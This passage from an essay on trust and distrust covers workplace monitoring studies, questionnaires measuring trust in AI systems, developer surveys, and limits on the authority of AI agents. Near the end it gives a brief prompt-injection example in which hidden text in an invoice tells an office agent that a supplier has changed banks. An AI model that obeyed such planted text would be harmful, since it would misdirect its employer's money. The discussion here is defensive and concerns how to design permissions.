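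In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the candidate before the accusation and immediately after it, without hearing her response. An accusation of ignorance lowered her competence rating by 2.96 points and her integrity rating by 1.81. An accusation of intent lowered her integrity rating by 2.97 points and her competence rating by 1.89. At first, doubt about either trait spread to the other by about the same amount. Kim and colleagues suggest that the students may have wondered what else would have come out if the interview had continued.

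These ratings show whether doubt spreads from one *quality* to another. The students did not answer the bookkeeper's manager's question, which is whether doubt should spread from one *task* to another, for example whether someone who files a false return would also take money from the petty cash. The students also had no history with the candidate. A manager who has seen three years of correct accounts has much more evidence to help him limit his doubt to one task.

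A second experiment, with 444 students, shows how a lapse in competence can lead people to doubt someone's integrity. The students also learned whether a state board had found the candidate guilty or cleared her. When the board found her guilty, they rated her integrity at 4.60 if she had apologised for ignorance, but at 2.62 if she had denied the accusation. That was almost the same as the rating for the candidate who had admitted to deliberate falsification (2.63). By the same logic, a bookkeeper who blames her own broken spreadsheet on the office junior risks making her manager doubt everything else she tells him if he finds out.

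Repeated failures may have a similar effect. *Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes research by Sitkin and Long on public organisations. People can often forgive an institution's lapses in reliability, but when contradictions seem to be part of its policies or culture, they suspect something more serious is wrong. A manager who has shown his bookkeeper four times how to fix a formula may likewise conclude that she does not care whether it works.

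### Judges and administrators in a reorganised court

Distrust can also grow because each side reacts to the other. In *Distrust in the Balance*, Bijlsma-Frankema, Sitkin and Weibel (2015) studied a reorganised court of law where judges and administrators had come to distrust each other. They drew on this case and on earlier research into distrust, conflict escalation, and relations between professionals and their organisations to develop a theory in which distrust grows through a self-amplifying cycle of perceptions and behaviour. They also used this cycle to suggest how distrust might be repaired.

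Such a cycle could start with a difference in values. Suppose the judges think a case should take as long as justice requires, while the administrators have to answer for the backlog. The administrators ask for a weekly count of finished cases. The judges conclude that the administrators care only about speed, and stop telling them about difficult cases. The administrators then suspect the judges of hiding something and ask for more figures. Guo and colleagues cite research by Tony Simons with a similar pattern, in which employees took the gap between their managers' words and deeds as a sign that the managers distrusted them, and distrusted the managers in return.

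A cycle like this need not continue until the relationship collapses. Suppose that an incident raises one side's distrust by 1 point, and that each side responds to any rise in the other's distrust with a rise *b* times as large. The total increase on both sides is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*), if *b* is less than 1.

With *b* at 0.5, the total is 2 points, about twice the damage the incident would have done alone. With *b* at 0.9, it is 10 points. If *b* is 1 or more, nothing in the cycle itself stops distrust from growing. Calming each side's reactions can therefore do more good than preventing one incident, especially for people who cannot easily stop working together.

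The cycle can also spread distrust to new domains. Guo and colleagues note that distrust can lead people to give negative evidence more weight than positive evidence. A judge who might once have blamed a double-booked courtroom on a muddle in the office may now suspect obstruction. He then treats a failure of reliability as evidence about values, much as the students did with the candidate who denied her ignorance.

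The court is a single case, and the researchers studied it because distrust had grown there. It can show how distrust might reinforce itself, but not how often this happens or why similar disputes die down elsewhere. It also concerns distrust between groups, where a judge may not know most of the administrators individually. The findings may not apply to a manager who works closely with one bookkeeper and can ask her what happened.

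### Different causes and different remedies

The case for separate remedies depends on whether trust and distrust have different causes. Guo and colleagues describe a study by Ou and Sia of websites for a made-up online vendor. Ou and Sia reasoned that photography tips would make customers trust a site that sold cameras, but that nobody would distrust a site for lacking them. Broken links on the payment pages, by contrast, would make customers distrustful, while working links would not add much trust. They found, as expected, that features a site needs to function mainly affected distrust, while features that made it helpful or attractive mainly affected trust.

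This fits the idea of separate causes but not Sitkin and Roth's account of them, because a broken link is a fault of competence. Russell Hardin held that distrust comes from doubts about a partner's intentions, and that someone who doubts only the partner's competence merely lacks trust in him. Cho found almost the reverse, in that competence did more to prevent distrust than to create trust, while benevolence did more to create trust than to prevent distrust. Perhaps people distrust whatever could hurt them. A customer typing in her card number can lose money through a badly built website as well as a dishonest one, whereas a partner in a joint project may have less to fear from incompetence than from betrayal.

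Other results suggest that trust and distrust can share a cause. In an experiment by Komiak and Benbasat, which Guo and colleagues also describe, personalised recommendations from an online shopping agent produced more trust and less distrust than impersonal ones.

Research on repairing relationships gives some reason to treat dishonesty differently from other faults. Guo and colleagues report a study by Desmet and others in which compensation for a breach of trust worked best when it was slightly more than the victim had lost. When the breach involved deception, the amount made no difference. So a bookkeeper who overpaid a supplier by mistake might repair the relationship by recovering the money, but one who claimed £70 for a dinner that never happened probably couldn't do so by paying it back. Guo and colleagues knew of no comparable study of whether compensation reduces distrust.

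When the board found that the candidate had deliberately filed the false return, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had confessed (2.63) or lied about it (2.72). They were much more willing to hire her if she had confessed (4.07 against 2.82), but lying made little difference on most other measures. An employee who expects to lose her reputation whether she confesses or not may as well deny what she did, which is a problem for anyone who relies on apologies. Kim and colleagues recommend that managers create stronger incentives for honesty.

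### Ability and integrity as causes on one scale

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis can accept nearly all of this. In their model, ability, benevolence and integrity are already separate causes of trust, so they can call for separate remedies. Similarly, doctors measure anaemia on one scale, the amount of haemoglobin in the blood, but the patient may need iron or vitamin B12 depending on why it is low. Distrust need not have a scale of its own just because a training course helps an unskilled bookkeeper but not a dishonest one.

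A single scale with a neutral middle can also explain Ou and Sia's finding that one set of features mainly affected trust and another mainly affected distrust. Repairing the payment page might move customers from distrust to neutral, and the photography tips might then move them from neutral to trust. If a distrust questionnaire measures only the lower half of the scale and a trust questionnaire only the upper half, each improvement will appear to affect a different attitude.

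The two explanations make different predictions about a site with good photography tips and a broken payment page. If trust and distrust are separate dimensions, adding the tips should increase customers' trust even if their distrust stays the same. If there is a single scale with a neutral middle, the tips can only reduce distrust until the payment page works. The explanations also differ on when a manager can start rebuilding trust in a bookkeeper he wants to keep after a false expense claim. If the dimensions are separate, he can start with work she does well while he still distrusts her over money. If each domain has only one scale, good work elsewhere may make her more useful to him, but he has to deal with his distrust over money before he can begin to trust her with it.

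## Whether checking someone's work means distrusting them

A manager who keeps his bookkeeper on after she files a false expense claim will probably check her claims for a while, because he distrusts her with them. He may also have a colleague review her year-end accounts, although she has got them right for years, and it is less clear that this check comes from distrust. The Russian proverb "trust but verify" implies that people can check the work of someone they trust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies put the proverb in their fourth cell, where trust and distrust are both high. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis hold that someone who trusts a partner in a domain doesn't need to verify the partner's work there. They disagree about whether trust can coexist with checking, but both treat checking as a sign of doubt about the person.

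### Vigilance among trusting employees

In the card sort at two English councils, ten employees felt strong trust and no distrust, and nine of them also chose the card "vigilant". This puzzled Saunders and colleagues, because the 1998 model lists vigilance as a sign of high distrust. In the interviews, a professional who trusted the organisation saw vigilance as positive and described watching the organisation for opportunities to take work forward. A technician who trusted colleagues was more cautious: "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure." The vigilant employees were not fearful and did not expect managers to harm them, although they seemed unsure about some official information. Saunders and colleagues suggest that these employees were vigilant because they wanted to do their jobs well or avoid being naive, and that vigilance may help to build trust.

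Probably fewer than nine in ten of these employees checked up on people they trusted. The professional was looking for opportunities, and only the technician described a precaution against colleagues. The "vigilant" card was also a poor sign of distrust. Only four of the seven strongly distrustful employees chose it, whereas all seven chose "wary and watchful", which few of the highly trusting employees chose. These groups are too small to show that trusting people are more vigilant, but the results don't support the idea that vigilance goes with distrust rather than trust.

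### When a check is worth its cost

The chance that something is wrong is only one of the things that make a check worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance of a fault, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the chance that a check would prevent the loss, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, the check pays for itself if

*pLe* > *c*.

Suppose a manager's trusted bookkeeper is about to transfer £100,000 for new equipment, and the manager thinks there is a 1% chance that the payment is wrong and the firm will lose the money. A colleague can check it for £200 worth of time and would prevent 90% of such losses. The check saves 0.01 × £100,000 × 0.9 = £900 on average, so the manager should pay for it. Now suppose a temporary clerk has prepared a £500 payment, and the manager thinks there is a 20% chance of losing that money. The same check would save only 0.20 × £500 × 0.9 = £90 on average, so it isn't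 worth the cost. The manager therefore has reason to check the bookkeeper's payment but not the clerk's, although he thinks the clerk's is twenty times as likely to be wrong.

Rearranging the formula shows that a check is worth its cost only if the chance of a fault is at least *c*/(*Le*), which is about 0.2% for the large transfer and 44% for the small payment. Someone who sees the manager check the transfer can conclude only that he puts the chance of a fault above 0.2%, which is compatible with a great deal of trust. If he paid £200 to check the clerk's £500, he would have to think a fault nearly as likely as not, or have some reason besides the money. Checking trivial work therefore reveals more distrust than checking important work. He also reveals distrust if he checks one employee's transfers but not another's when the sums are the same.

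A check may be worthwhile for reasons that have little to do with the employee. A fraudster might have sent the bookkeeper a convincing email with false bank details, or the supplier might have put the wrong account number on its invoice. A colleague who checks the payment protects the firm from these problems as well as from anything the bookkeeper might do wrong.

### Whether a check replaces trust

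Schoorman and colleagues have a good reply, because they define trust as willingness to be vulnerable, and a check reduces vulnerability. Without a check, the manager would lose £1,000 on average on a transfer like this (1% of £100,000). With one, he would lose only £100 on average, because the check misses a tenth of the faults. His average loss on the clerk's unchecked payment is also £100 (20% of £500), even though he has a much better opinion of the bookkeeper. If trust is the risk someone will accept from another person, the manager needs less trust to leave the transfer to the bookkeeper when it will be checked.

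However, their definition concerns what he is willing to risk, which can be more than he actually risks. One way to find out is to ask what he would do if the colleague who checks payments were off sick. If he would send the money anyway to avoid a late delivery, he was already willing to be vulnerable to the bookkeeper, and the check was a minor extra precaution. If he would hold the payment until the colleague came back, he is relying on the check, and Schoorman and colleagues are right that he does not trust the bookkeeper to make the transfer alone.

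A manager who checks a large transfer before it goes out does not necessarily distrust the employee who prepared it. He is 99% sure that the payment is right, and he might choose her over anyone else in the firm to prepare it. If distrust were simply the absence of trust, he would count as somewhat distrustful of his best employee because the sum is large. Defining distrust as a confident negative expectation avoids this result, since he then has high trust and low distrust, but it also means that "trust but verify" need not involve high distrust. The fourth cell, high trust with high distrust, suits people who verify because they expect to find something wrong, like the Italian journalists who relied on politicians for information and checked what they said.

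### What a supervisor learns from checking

Checks can also help a manager judge how far to trust an employee, but this depends on whether the employee knew they were coming. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland in which participants played the supervisor of two fictitious subordinates. Both subordinates completed similar tasks, but one was monitored more than the other. Participants trusted the less monitored subordinate more, probably because they gave the monitoring some of the credit for the other one's good work. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan similarly found in 2002 that people who saw a partner behave well after signing a contract attributed the good behaviour to the contract.

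A supervisor may monitor an employee because he is unsure of her, then discount her good work because he was monitoring her. He then never finds a reason to stop, and she has no way to show him that she is honest, even if she is.

Schweitzer and colleagues found that people can make the opposite mistake. In the first of their four studies, they anonymously paired 182 people at an American university for repeated rounds of a trust game. One player started each round with five points and could pass any number of them to the other, who received four times as many and decided how many to return. If the first player passed two points and got four back, the first finished the round with seven points and the second with four. The first player learned how many points came back in each monitored round, but had to wait until the end of the experiment to learn this for the other rounds. The researchers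 varied how often they monitored rounds and whether the second player knew in advance which ones.

Second players behaved well when they knew they would be monitored, but exploited their partners when they knew they would not be. The first players did not foresee how strategic their partners would be. Monitoring increased trust over time, but the first players misplaced that trust in rounds they couldn't see, because they took good behaviour in the monitored rounds as a sign of trustworthiness.

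The two experiments may differ because Strickland's participants compared two people whose work was much the same, which would have drawn attention to the monitoring. The players each had only one partner, so they had no one to compare. A manager with one bookkeeper is more like the players. If he goes through her expenses on the first Monday of every month, he may come to trust her because of claims she prepared knowing he would check them. But real employees have more to lose than points in a game, so they may be less willing to cheat when nobody is looking.

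Unannounced checks are better evidence, because an employee who doesn't know which claims the manager will check can't be more honest in those than in the rest. Even infrequent checks can deter false claims. Suppose the manager checks one claim in ten, chosen at random, and always detects a false claim when he checks it. A bookkeeper who adds a false £60 claim has a 90% chance of keeping the money, which is worth £54 on average, and a 10% chance of getting caught. If getting caught would cost her more than £540, she would lose money on average by making the claim, and losing her job would cost far more than that.

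A clean record under random checks is good evidence that the claims he did not check are also honest, as long as the checks continue. It is weaker evidence of what she would do if he abolished them. Schweitzer and colleagues similarly use "compliance" for good behaviour when others could observe and punish bad behaviour, and "trustworthiness" for good behaviour when they couldn't.

### How people react to controls

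The formula for when a check is worthwhile leaves out its effect on the person checked. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that employers who monitor their staff may signal that they expect them to shirk when nobody is watching. If employees resent this and work less hard, the firm should subtract the lost effort from the benefit of the check. This could affect many employers. In a 2014 survey by the American Management Association, which Schweitzer and colleagues cite, 66% of managers said they monitored employees' internet use and 43% said they monitored email.

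Akerlof and Kranton (2008), in *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups*, draw on workers' own accounts, including that of Mike, who deliberately dents the steel he handles. In their model, supervised workers come to see themselves as opponents of the firm. The firm learns more about what they do and can match their pay to it more precisely, but it has to pay resentful workers more to act in its interest. Unsupervised workers are less hostile, but they may become loyal to their own group and adopt an informal rule against producing too much, so removing supervision can also reduce output. The accounts show that some workers hate supervision, although workers with a grievance may have more to say about it than those who hardly notice their supervisor.

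There is experimental evidence that control can reduce effort. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a game in which one player, the agent, does work that benefits another, the principal. Before the agent chose how much to do, the principal could impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one. When asked how they felt, most of those who reacted badly said they saw the decision to impose a minimum as a signal of distrust.

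The principal's earnings did not move steadily in one direction as the control became stricter. In an invented example, a firm has ten workers, eight who would willingly produce 30 units each and two who would produce nothing. With no minimum, the firm gets 240 units. A minimum of 5 gets 10 units from the two idle workers but offends the other eight, who cut their output to 15 each, so the total falls to 130. With a minimum of 28, all ten produce 28 units, however offended they are, and the total rises to 280. A weak control can be worse than either a strict one or none, because it offends the willing workers without getting much from the others.

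A check might not have the same effect as a minimum. A minimum takes away some of the agent's choices, and agents may have resented that as well as the distrust. A manager who reads finished accounts leaves the bookkeeper free to prepare them as she thinks best. But a manager who imposes a minimum does not have to watch anyone, and some people would find that easier to bear than being watched.

Researchers can separate the effect of feeling distrusted from the effect of the arrangement itself by leaving some decisions to chance. In a laboratory experiment reported in *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026), one of two workers receives more responsibility than the other for a manager's earnings, with no effect on either worker's wages. Sometimes the manager chooses which worker gets more, and sometimes a random device does. A random choice doesn't reflect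 the manager's opinion of the workers, so if they respond differently when he chooses, the likely reason is what they think his choice reveals about that opinion. A firm could test its checks the same way, by comparing employees a manager picked for checking with employees picked by lottery.

### Rules for everyone and checks on suspects

Luhmann argued that distrust built into procedures can help personal trust grow, but for this to happen employees have to be able to tell that a check is impersonal. Suppose a manager has 100 employees and suspects ten of them of padding their expenses. If he checks everybody, an employee learns nothing about his opinion of her from being checked. If he instead uses his judgement and checks eight of the ten he suspects and nine of the other 90, eight of the 17 employees he checks are suspects. An employee who knows his habits and is checked should then raise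 her estimate of the chance that he suspects her from 10% to 47%. This gives her a reason to take offence that she would not have if he ran the same check on everybody.

The firm can also base its checks on the amount at stake. If about 1% of payments have something wrong with them, and a check costs £200 and prevents 90% of losses, checking is worthwhile for any payment above £200/(0.01 × 0.9), or about £22,000. A rule that a second person must check every payment above that figure, including the manager's own, is not a judgement on the bookkeeper. But if the manager introduces a rule about receipts the week after catching her in a false claim, everyone in the office will know it is aimed at her.

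Evidence from workplaces is mixed. The sociologist Alan Fox argued in 1974 that the amount of discretion managers give employees affects trust between them. If so, a tightly controlled job would create distrust even if everyone had the same job. William Roche later contested Fox's analysis. Schweitzer and colleagues cite research by Brian Niehoff and Robert Moorman in which effective monitoring made managers seem fair, which is plausible where careful workers would otherwise have to cover for careless ones. At the English councils, many of the 16 employees who had weak trust in their employer and no distrust attributed that trust partly to job security policies. This fits Luhmann's idea that impersonal rules can support trust, but because those policies protect employees from managers, it doesn't show that rules for monitoring employees have the same effect.

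Firms can't avoid the problem by giving up checks. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners estimated in 2012 that a typical organisation loses about 5% of its revenue to fraud by its own people, including theft and inflated expenses. A manager who has caught an employee in a false claim also has a good reason to check her more than he checks her colleagues. She already knows that he suspects her, so he would gain little by pretending that the extra checks were routine. Unannounced checks at least give her a chance to build a record that is evidence of her honesty, which she could not do if he stopped her from claiming expenses or approved her claims without looking.

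An employee may also want someone to check her work. If money goes missing from an account that only the bookkeeper handles, she is the obvious suspect, but if every payment needs a second signature, someone else can confirm what she did. A reviewer may also catch an honest mistake before she is reprimanded for it. Consent may make even a binding control less offensive, since Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum effort requirement often did not reduce effort when both sides had agreed to it. Consent means less in an office, where the bookkeeper may agree to a check because refusing would look like an admission of guilt. Her manager would learn more about whether she accepts the check by asking her to help design it and changing any part she objects to.

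## Measuring trust and distrust in AI systems

Most researchers who study trust in AI have not measured distrust separately. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which estimated that 89% of publications on trust in AI used questionnaires, while only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measured distrust. The most popular questionnaire is a list of twelve statements about automated systems, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury developed for the US Air Force and published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) had already concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and need only one scale.

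### From words to a questionnaire

Jian and colleagues began by asking seven graduate students of linguistics or English to judge whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied 38 more words. The researchers kept 96 words and asked 120 people to rate how closely each was related to trust or to distrust. Some participants thought of trust in people, some of trust in automated systems and some of trust in general. For automated systems, the average ratings for trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.95.

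That figure describes the meanings of words. Each participant rated the words for either trust or distrust, and nobody judged an actual machine. If people rated how closely "umbrella", "puddle" and "sunglasses" were related to rain and to sunshine, the two sets of ratings would also be strongly negatively correlated, yet it can rain while the sun is out. The result is a more careful version of the argument from dictionaries, but it still doesn't show whether someone can trust and distrust a machine at the same time.

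To write the statements, Jian and colleagues had 30 more people compare 30 of the words in pairs. They then grouped the words that seemed most alike. They turned a group containing "deception", "lie" and "phony" into "The system is deceptive", and one containing "honesty", "friendship" and "love" into "The system is reliable". HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the questionnaire, objects that the researchers did not report how they turned words into statements, and that they may never have tested the statements.

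People rate twelve statements about the system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five concern deception, underhanded behaviour, suspicion of the system's intent or output, wariness and harmful outcomes. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Some researchers reverse the first five ratings and average all twelve, while others calculate separate scores for distrust and trust.

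### Videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car

Scharowski and colleagues tested which method suits AI in a study whose final version appeared in 2025. They recruited 1,500 people online and kept 1,485, all living in the United States, after removing unusable responses. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one, in a staged scene, approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed the questionnaire, then others on their emotions and on trust in that situation.

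A one-factor model fit the answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.887. A two-factor model, which separated the five distrust statements from the seven trust statements, fit better. Its index was 0.952, just above the study's threshold of 0.95, but its error measure was 0.103 and should have been below 0.06. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers always report separate scores for trust and distrust.

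The average scores, however, look much as they would if trust and distrust were opposites.

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Sum of the two | Perceived risk (0–100) | Negative emotion (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 6.88 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 6.81 | 46 | 1.58 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 7.00 | 39 | 1.44 |
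| Car, pedestrian in danger | 2.06 | 4.95 | 7.01 | 89 | 2.25 |

Wrong answers lowered trust in the chatbot by 2.57 points and raised distrust by 2.50. Dangerous driving lowered trust in the car by 2.04 and raised distrust by 2.05. The sum of the trust and distrust scores hardly changed between videos.

Individual viewers were less consistent. Across all the answers, trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, but part of this came from the contrast between good and bad videos. Among people who watched the same video, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46. The tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, which also complicates the questionnaires given to employees, could explain this difference. Each video had over 700 randomly assigned viewers, so the tendency would be about the same in every group and would not affect comparisons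 between videos, but it would weaken the correlation between individuals. Two separate attitudes that both responded to the same videos could also produce these results.

The findings on emotion are just as hard to interpret. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive emotion and −0.32 with negative emotion, while distrust correlated at −0.17 and 0.46. Scharowski and colleagues point out that if trust and distrust were exact opposites, their correlations with each kind of emotion would be equal in size. They take the difference as support for the view of Lewicki and his co-authors that trust goes with positive feelings and distrust with negative ones. But people who tend to choose high numbers would do so for emotions too, which would make all four correlations more positive. If the underlying correlations were ±0.29 with positive emotion and ±0.39 with negative emotion, raising them by 0.12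 and 0.07 would give the same four figures.

### Wording, order and later studies

All five distrust statements are unfavourable, and all seven trust statements are favourable. The distrust statements also come first, so people may answer them in one frame of mind and the rest in another. Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their two factors, as other researchers have found with questionnaires on websites. They reply that theory gives good grounds for separating trust from distrust. That is a reason to look for two attitudes, but it can't show that this questionnaire measures them. A better test would shuffle the statements and mix favourable and unfavourable wording within each scale, which is the usual remedy.

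The usual wording or order of the items may also affect the scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found evidence that the survey's original version skews ratings in the system's favour.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors when people read descriptions of AI systems, including a medical app and a flight-booking app. In their first study, the item "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both factors. They could not rule out that wording affected the result or that a single broader attitude lay behind both factors, and they continued to use one score.

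They also made a short version with three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust. It has no distrust statements, yet it predicted whether people intended to use an AI assistant about as well as the full version did. So distrust seems to add little to trust in predicting intended use. It might add more in predicting something else, such as how often people check the output, just as distrust of colleagues predicted mistreatment better than trust did.

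Other researchers have designed separate trust and distrust scores from the start. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) did so for medical advice in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They argue that reporting trust and distrust separately allows a more complete evaluation. A low trust score alone cannot distinguish a patient who expects bad advice from one who has never used the system.

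None of this shows that people both trust and distrust an AI system with the same task. Each system in the videos behaved either well or badly throughout, so viewers had little reason to feel both. Scharowski and colleagues illustrate high trust with high distrust by describing someone who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis could describe this with one trust scale for poems and another for references.

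### Can people distrust software?

Hawley argues that you distrust someone only if you think she has a commitment and doubt that she will keep it. A spreadsheet has no commitments, so if its totals are wrong, you stop relying on it but don't distrust it. A chatbot is a harder case because it can write "I will check these references". Hawley allows commitments to be implicit or to come with a role, so perhaps this counts as one. But someone who breaks a commitment normally has to answer for it, and it is unclear how a chatbot could do so beyond displaying an apology. The company that sells the chatbot can answer for its own advertising and contracts. On this account, much apparent distrust of AI is either a lack of reliance on a product or distrust of the company behind it.

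On the expectations account, distrust requires only a confident expectation that something will behave badly. A pedestrian who is sure that a self-driving car will not stop distrusts it, whether or not anyone has promised that it will. Scharowski and colleagues use a similarly broad definition of trust from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, who describe it as an attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. One drawback of the expectations account is that it might count wariness of a rotten ladder as distrust. Its defenders can limit distrust to things that respond to their surroundings, which would include the car but exclude the ladder. Or they can accept that people distrust ladders, because people take much the same precautions with a rotten ladder as with a car they distrust.

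The expectations account is enough for deciding whether to use an AI system and how closely to check it, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not anyone broke a commitment. Hawley's account is more useful after a wrong answer has caused harm, when people have to decide whom to blame and who owes them an apology.

The questionnaire by Jian and colleagues fits neither account neatly because it includes items on deception and intent as well as harm. Viewers gave the chatbot that called the sky brown almost as high a distrust score as the car that endangered a pedestrian, although they found the car much riskier and more upsetting. This makes sense if distrust scores reflect how confidently people expect a failure, however much damage it would do. But some viewers may have thought the chatbot was lying, and others may have called it deceptive because they had no way to rate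 it as useless. A clearer questionnaire would include items on how likely the system is to give a false answer or injure someone, and separate items on intent.

People may think about machines somewhat differently from how they think about each other. McGrath and colleagues found that a general tendency to trust machines was usually related to trust in particular AI systems, while a general tendency to trust other people mostly had no clear relationship with it. In the earlier word study, people gave less extreme ratings for distrust between people than for trust between people, but their ratings for machines showed no such gap. Jian and colleagues suggest that thinking about distrusting people may be unpleasant. If so, some people may say they distrust a machine when they would say only that they lacked trust in a colleague with the same faults.

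### What software developers report

Programmers use AI a great deal and often say they distrust it. In a survey by the programming website Stack Overflow (2025), 84% of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to, and 47.1% used them daily. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% distrusted the accuracy of these tools, 33% trusted it and 3% trusted it highly. A year earlier, 31% did not trust the tools' accuracy, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. The exact level of trust is uncertain, because ADTmag also cites a Stack Overflow analysis that put it at 29%.

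A developer can use a tool without trusting it. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code herself, or 5 minutes to get a version from an AI tool and check it. If the code is wrong, she throws it away and writes her own. If the tool is right with probability *q*, trying it saves her an average of 30*q* minutes of writing and takes 5 minutes, so it is worth using if *q* is more than 5/30, or about 17%. She could expect the code to be wrong four times out of five and still save a minute on average by trying it.

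The calculation assumes that she can check the tool's answers quickly and reliably. If she needed 20 minutes to find the faults, the tool would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time. ADTmag reports that 66% of respondents to the 2025 survey complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. People also use tools for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* uses AI agents for work he used to enjoy, and says he will be left behind if he doesn't keep up.

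Failing to check AI output is not good evidence of trust either. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Some of the others may have been short of time or writing a throwaway prototype.

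The 2025 figures do not show that anyone both trusted and distrusted the tools. The 33% who trusted them and the 46% who distrusted them seem to have chosen different answers to a single question, which would have prevented anyone from reporting both attitudes. In answer to another question, 84% said they used the tools or planned to. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them (84 + 46 − 100) distrusted the tools' accuracy but used them or planned to, though using a tool does not necessarily mean trusting it.

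In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, published on 6 October, 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered a question about use had adopted coding assistants or agents (AI systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves), according to Libnanews' *Developers*. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of developers used no AI tools. These figures do not show a fall in use since 2025, because Stack Overflow changed the question, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. It adds that respondents volunteer for the survey, so they may not represent developers in general.

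Libnanews reports that almost half of respondents in 2026 said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. Trust as Mayer and colleagues define it does not depend on being able to check, so they would hardly call the first attitude trust. The second figure does not show that the other 93.4% distrust AI, because a developer who thinks a tool is right 99% of the time might still refuse to let it delete a customer database.

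## Giving AI systems authority in some domains and not others

A developer can give an AI tool the authority to write code but not to delete a customer database. Firms already limit people's authority in this way. For example, a bookkeeper may prepare payments but not open the personnel files. Limits on software can be finer, because a program can act only through the logins and tools it has.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for such limits on AI agents. An agent would have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, sometimes after a person approves. A permission can also be limited to certain operations, so that an agent may read certain rows of a database but not change them. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol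 for agents that handle money, describes the framework as conceptual, with implementation left open.

Spending limits can work in a similar way. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The authority lapses at the second time, and she can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

### An office agent

Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent draft letters and reports and file them in client folders. The agent may also propose payments by filling in the payee, amount and invoice number, but only the manager can release the money. It has no access to personnel records.

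A manager has read many of an agent's drafts and trusts it to write them, but he does not let it delete files or send letters. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible, and sending an external email or deleting a database as irreversible. The manager's limit probably reflects low trust rather than distrust. He has no particular reason to think the agent would choose badly when deleting files, but he has never seen it choose, and a mistake could lose him a contract.

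The manager might limit the agent's payments because of either low trust or distrust. If the agent has never matched invoices to orders, he has low trust in it. If he gave it forged invoices in a trial and it proposed paying most of them, he now expects it to lose the firm's money. That is distrust on the expectations account, even though the agent meant no harm. He may also be worried about other people. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid permissions. For example, an invoice might contain hidden text telling the agent that a supplier has changed banks.

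The manager may have barred the agent from personnel records because it doesn't need to know anyone's salary to write a letter, not because he has low trust in it or distrusts it. He would also keep the records from a temporary clerk he thought perfectly honest. The ban would reflect distrust if he imposed it because an earlier version of the agent had repeatedly copied details of sick leave into letters to clients.

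The list of permissions doesn't show the manager's attitude toward the agent, because the entry for payments is "propose only" whether the agent is untested or has failed badly.

Some limits protect the firm regardless of why the manager set them. Suppose the manager later lets the agent pay small invoices by itself, up to £500 each. If it makes 40 wrong payments a day and nobody notices for five days, the firm could lose £100,000. A daily limit of £2,000 on total payments would reduce the possible loss to £10,000. Whether the agent is careless, deceived or malicious, the most the firm can lose is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices.

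### One model with different limits for different users

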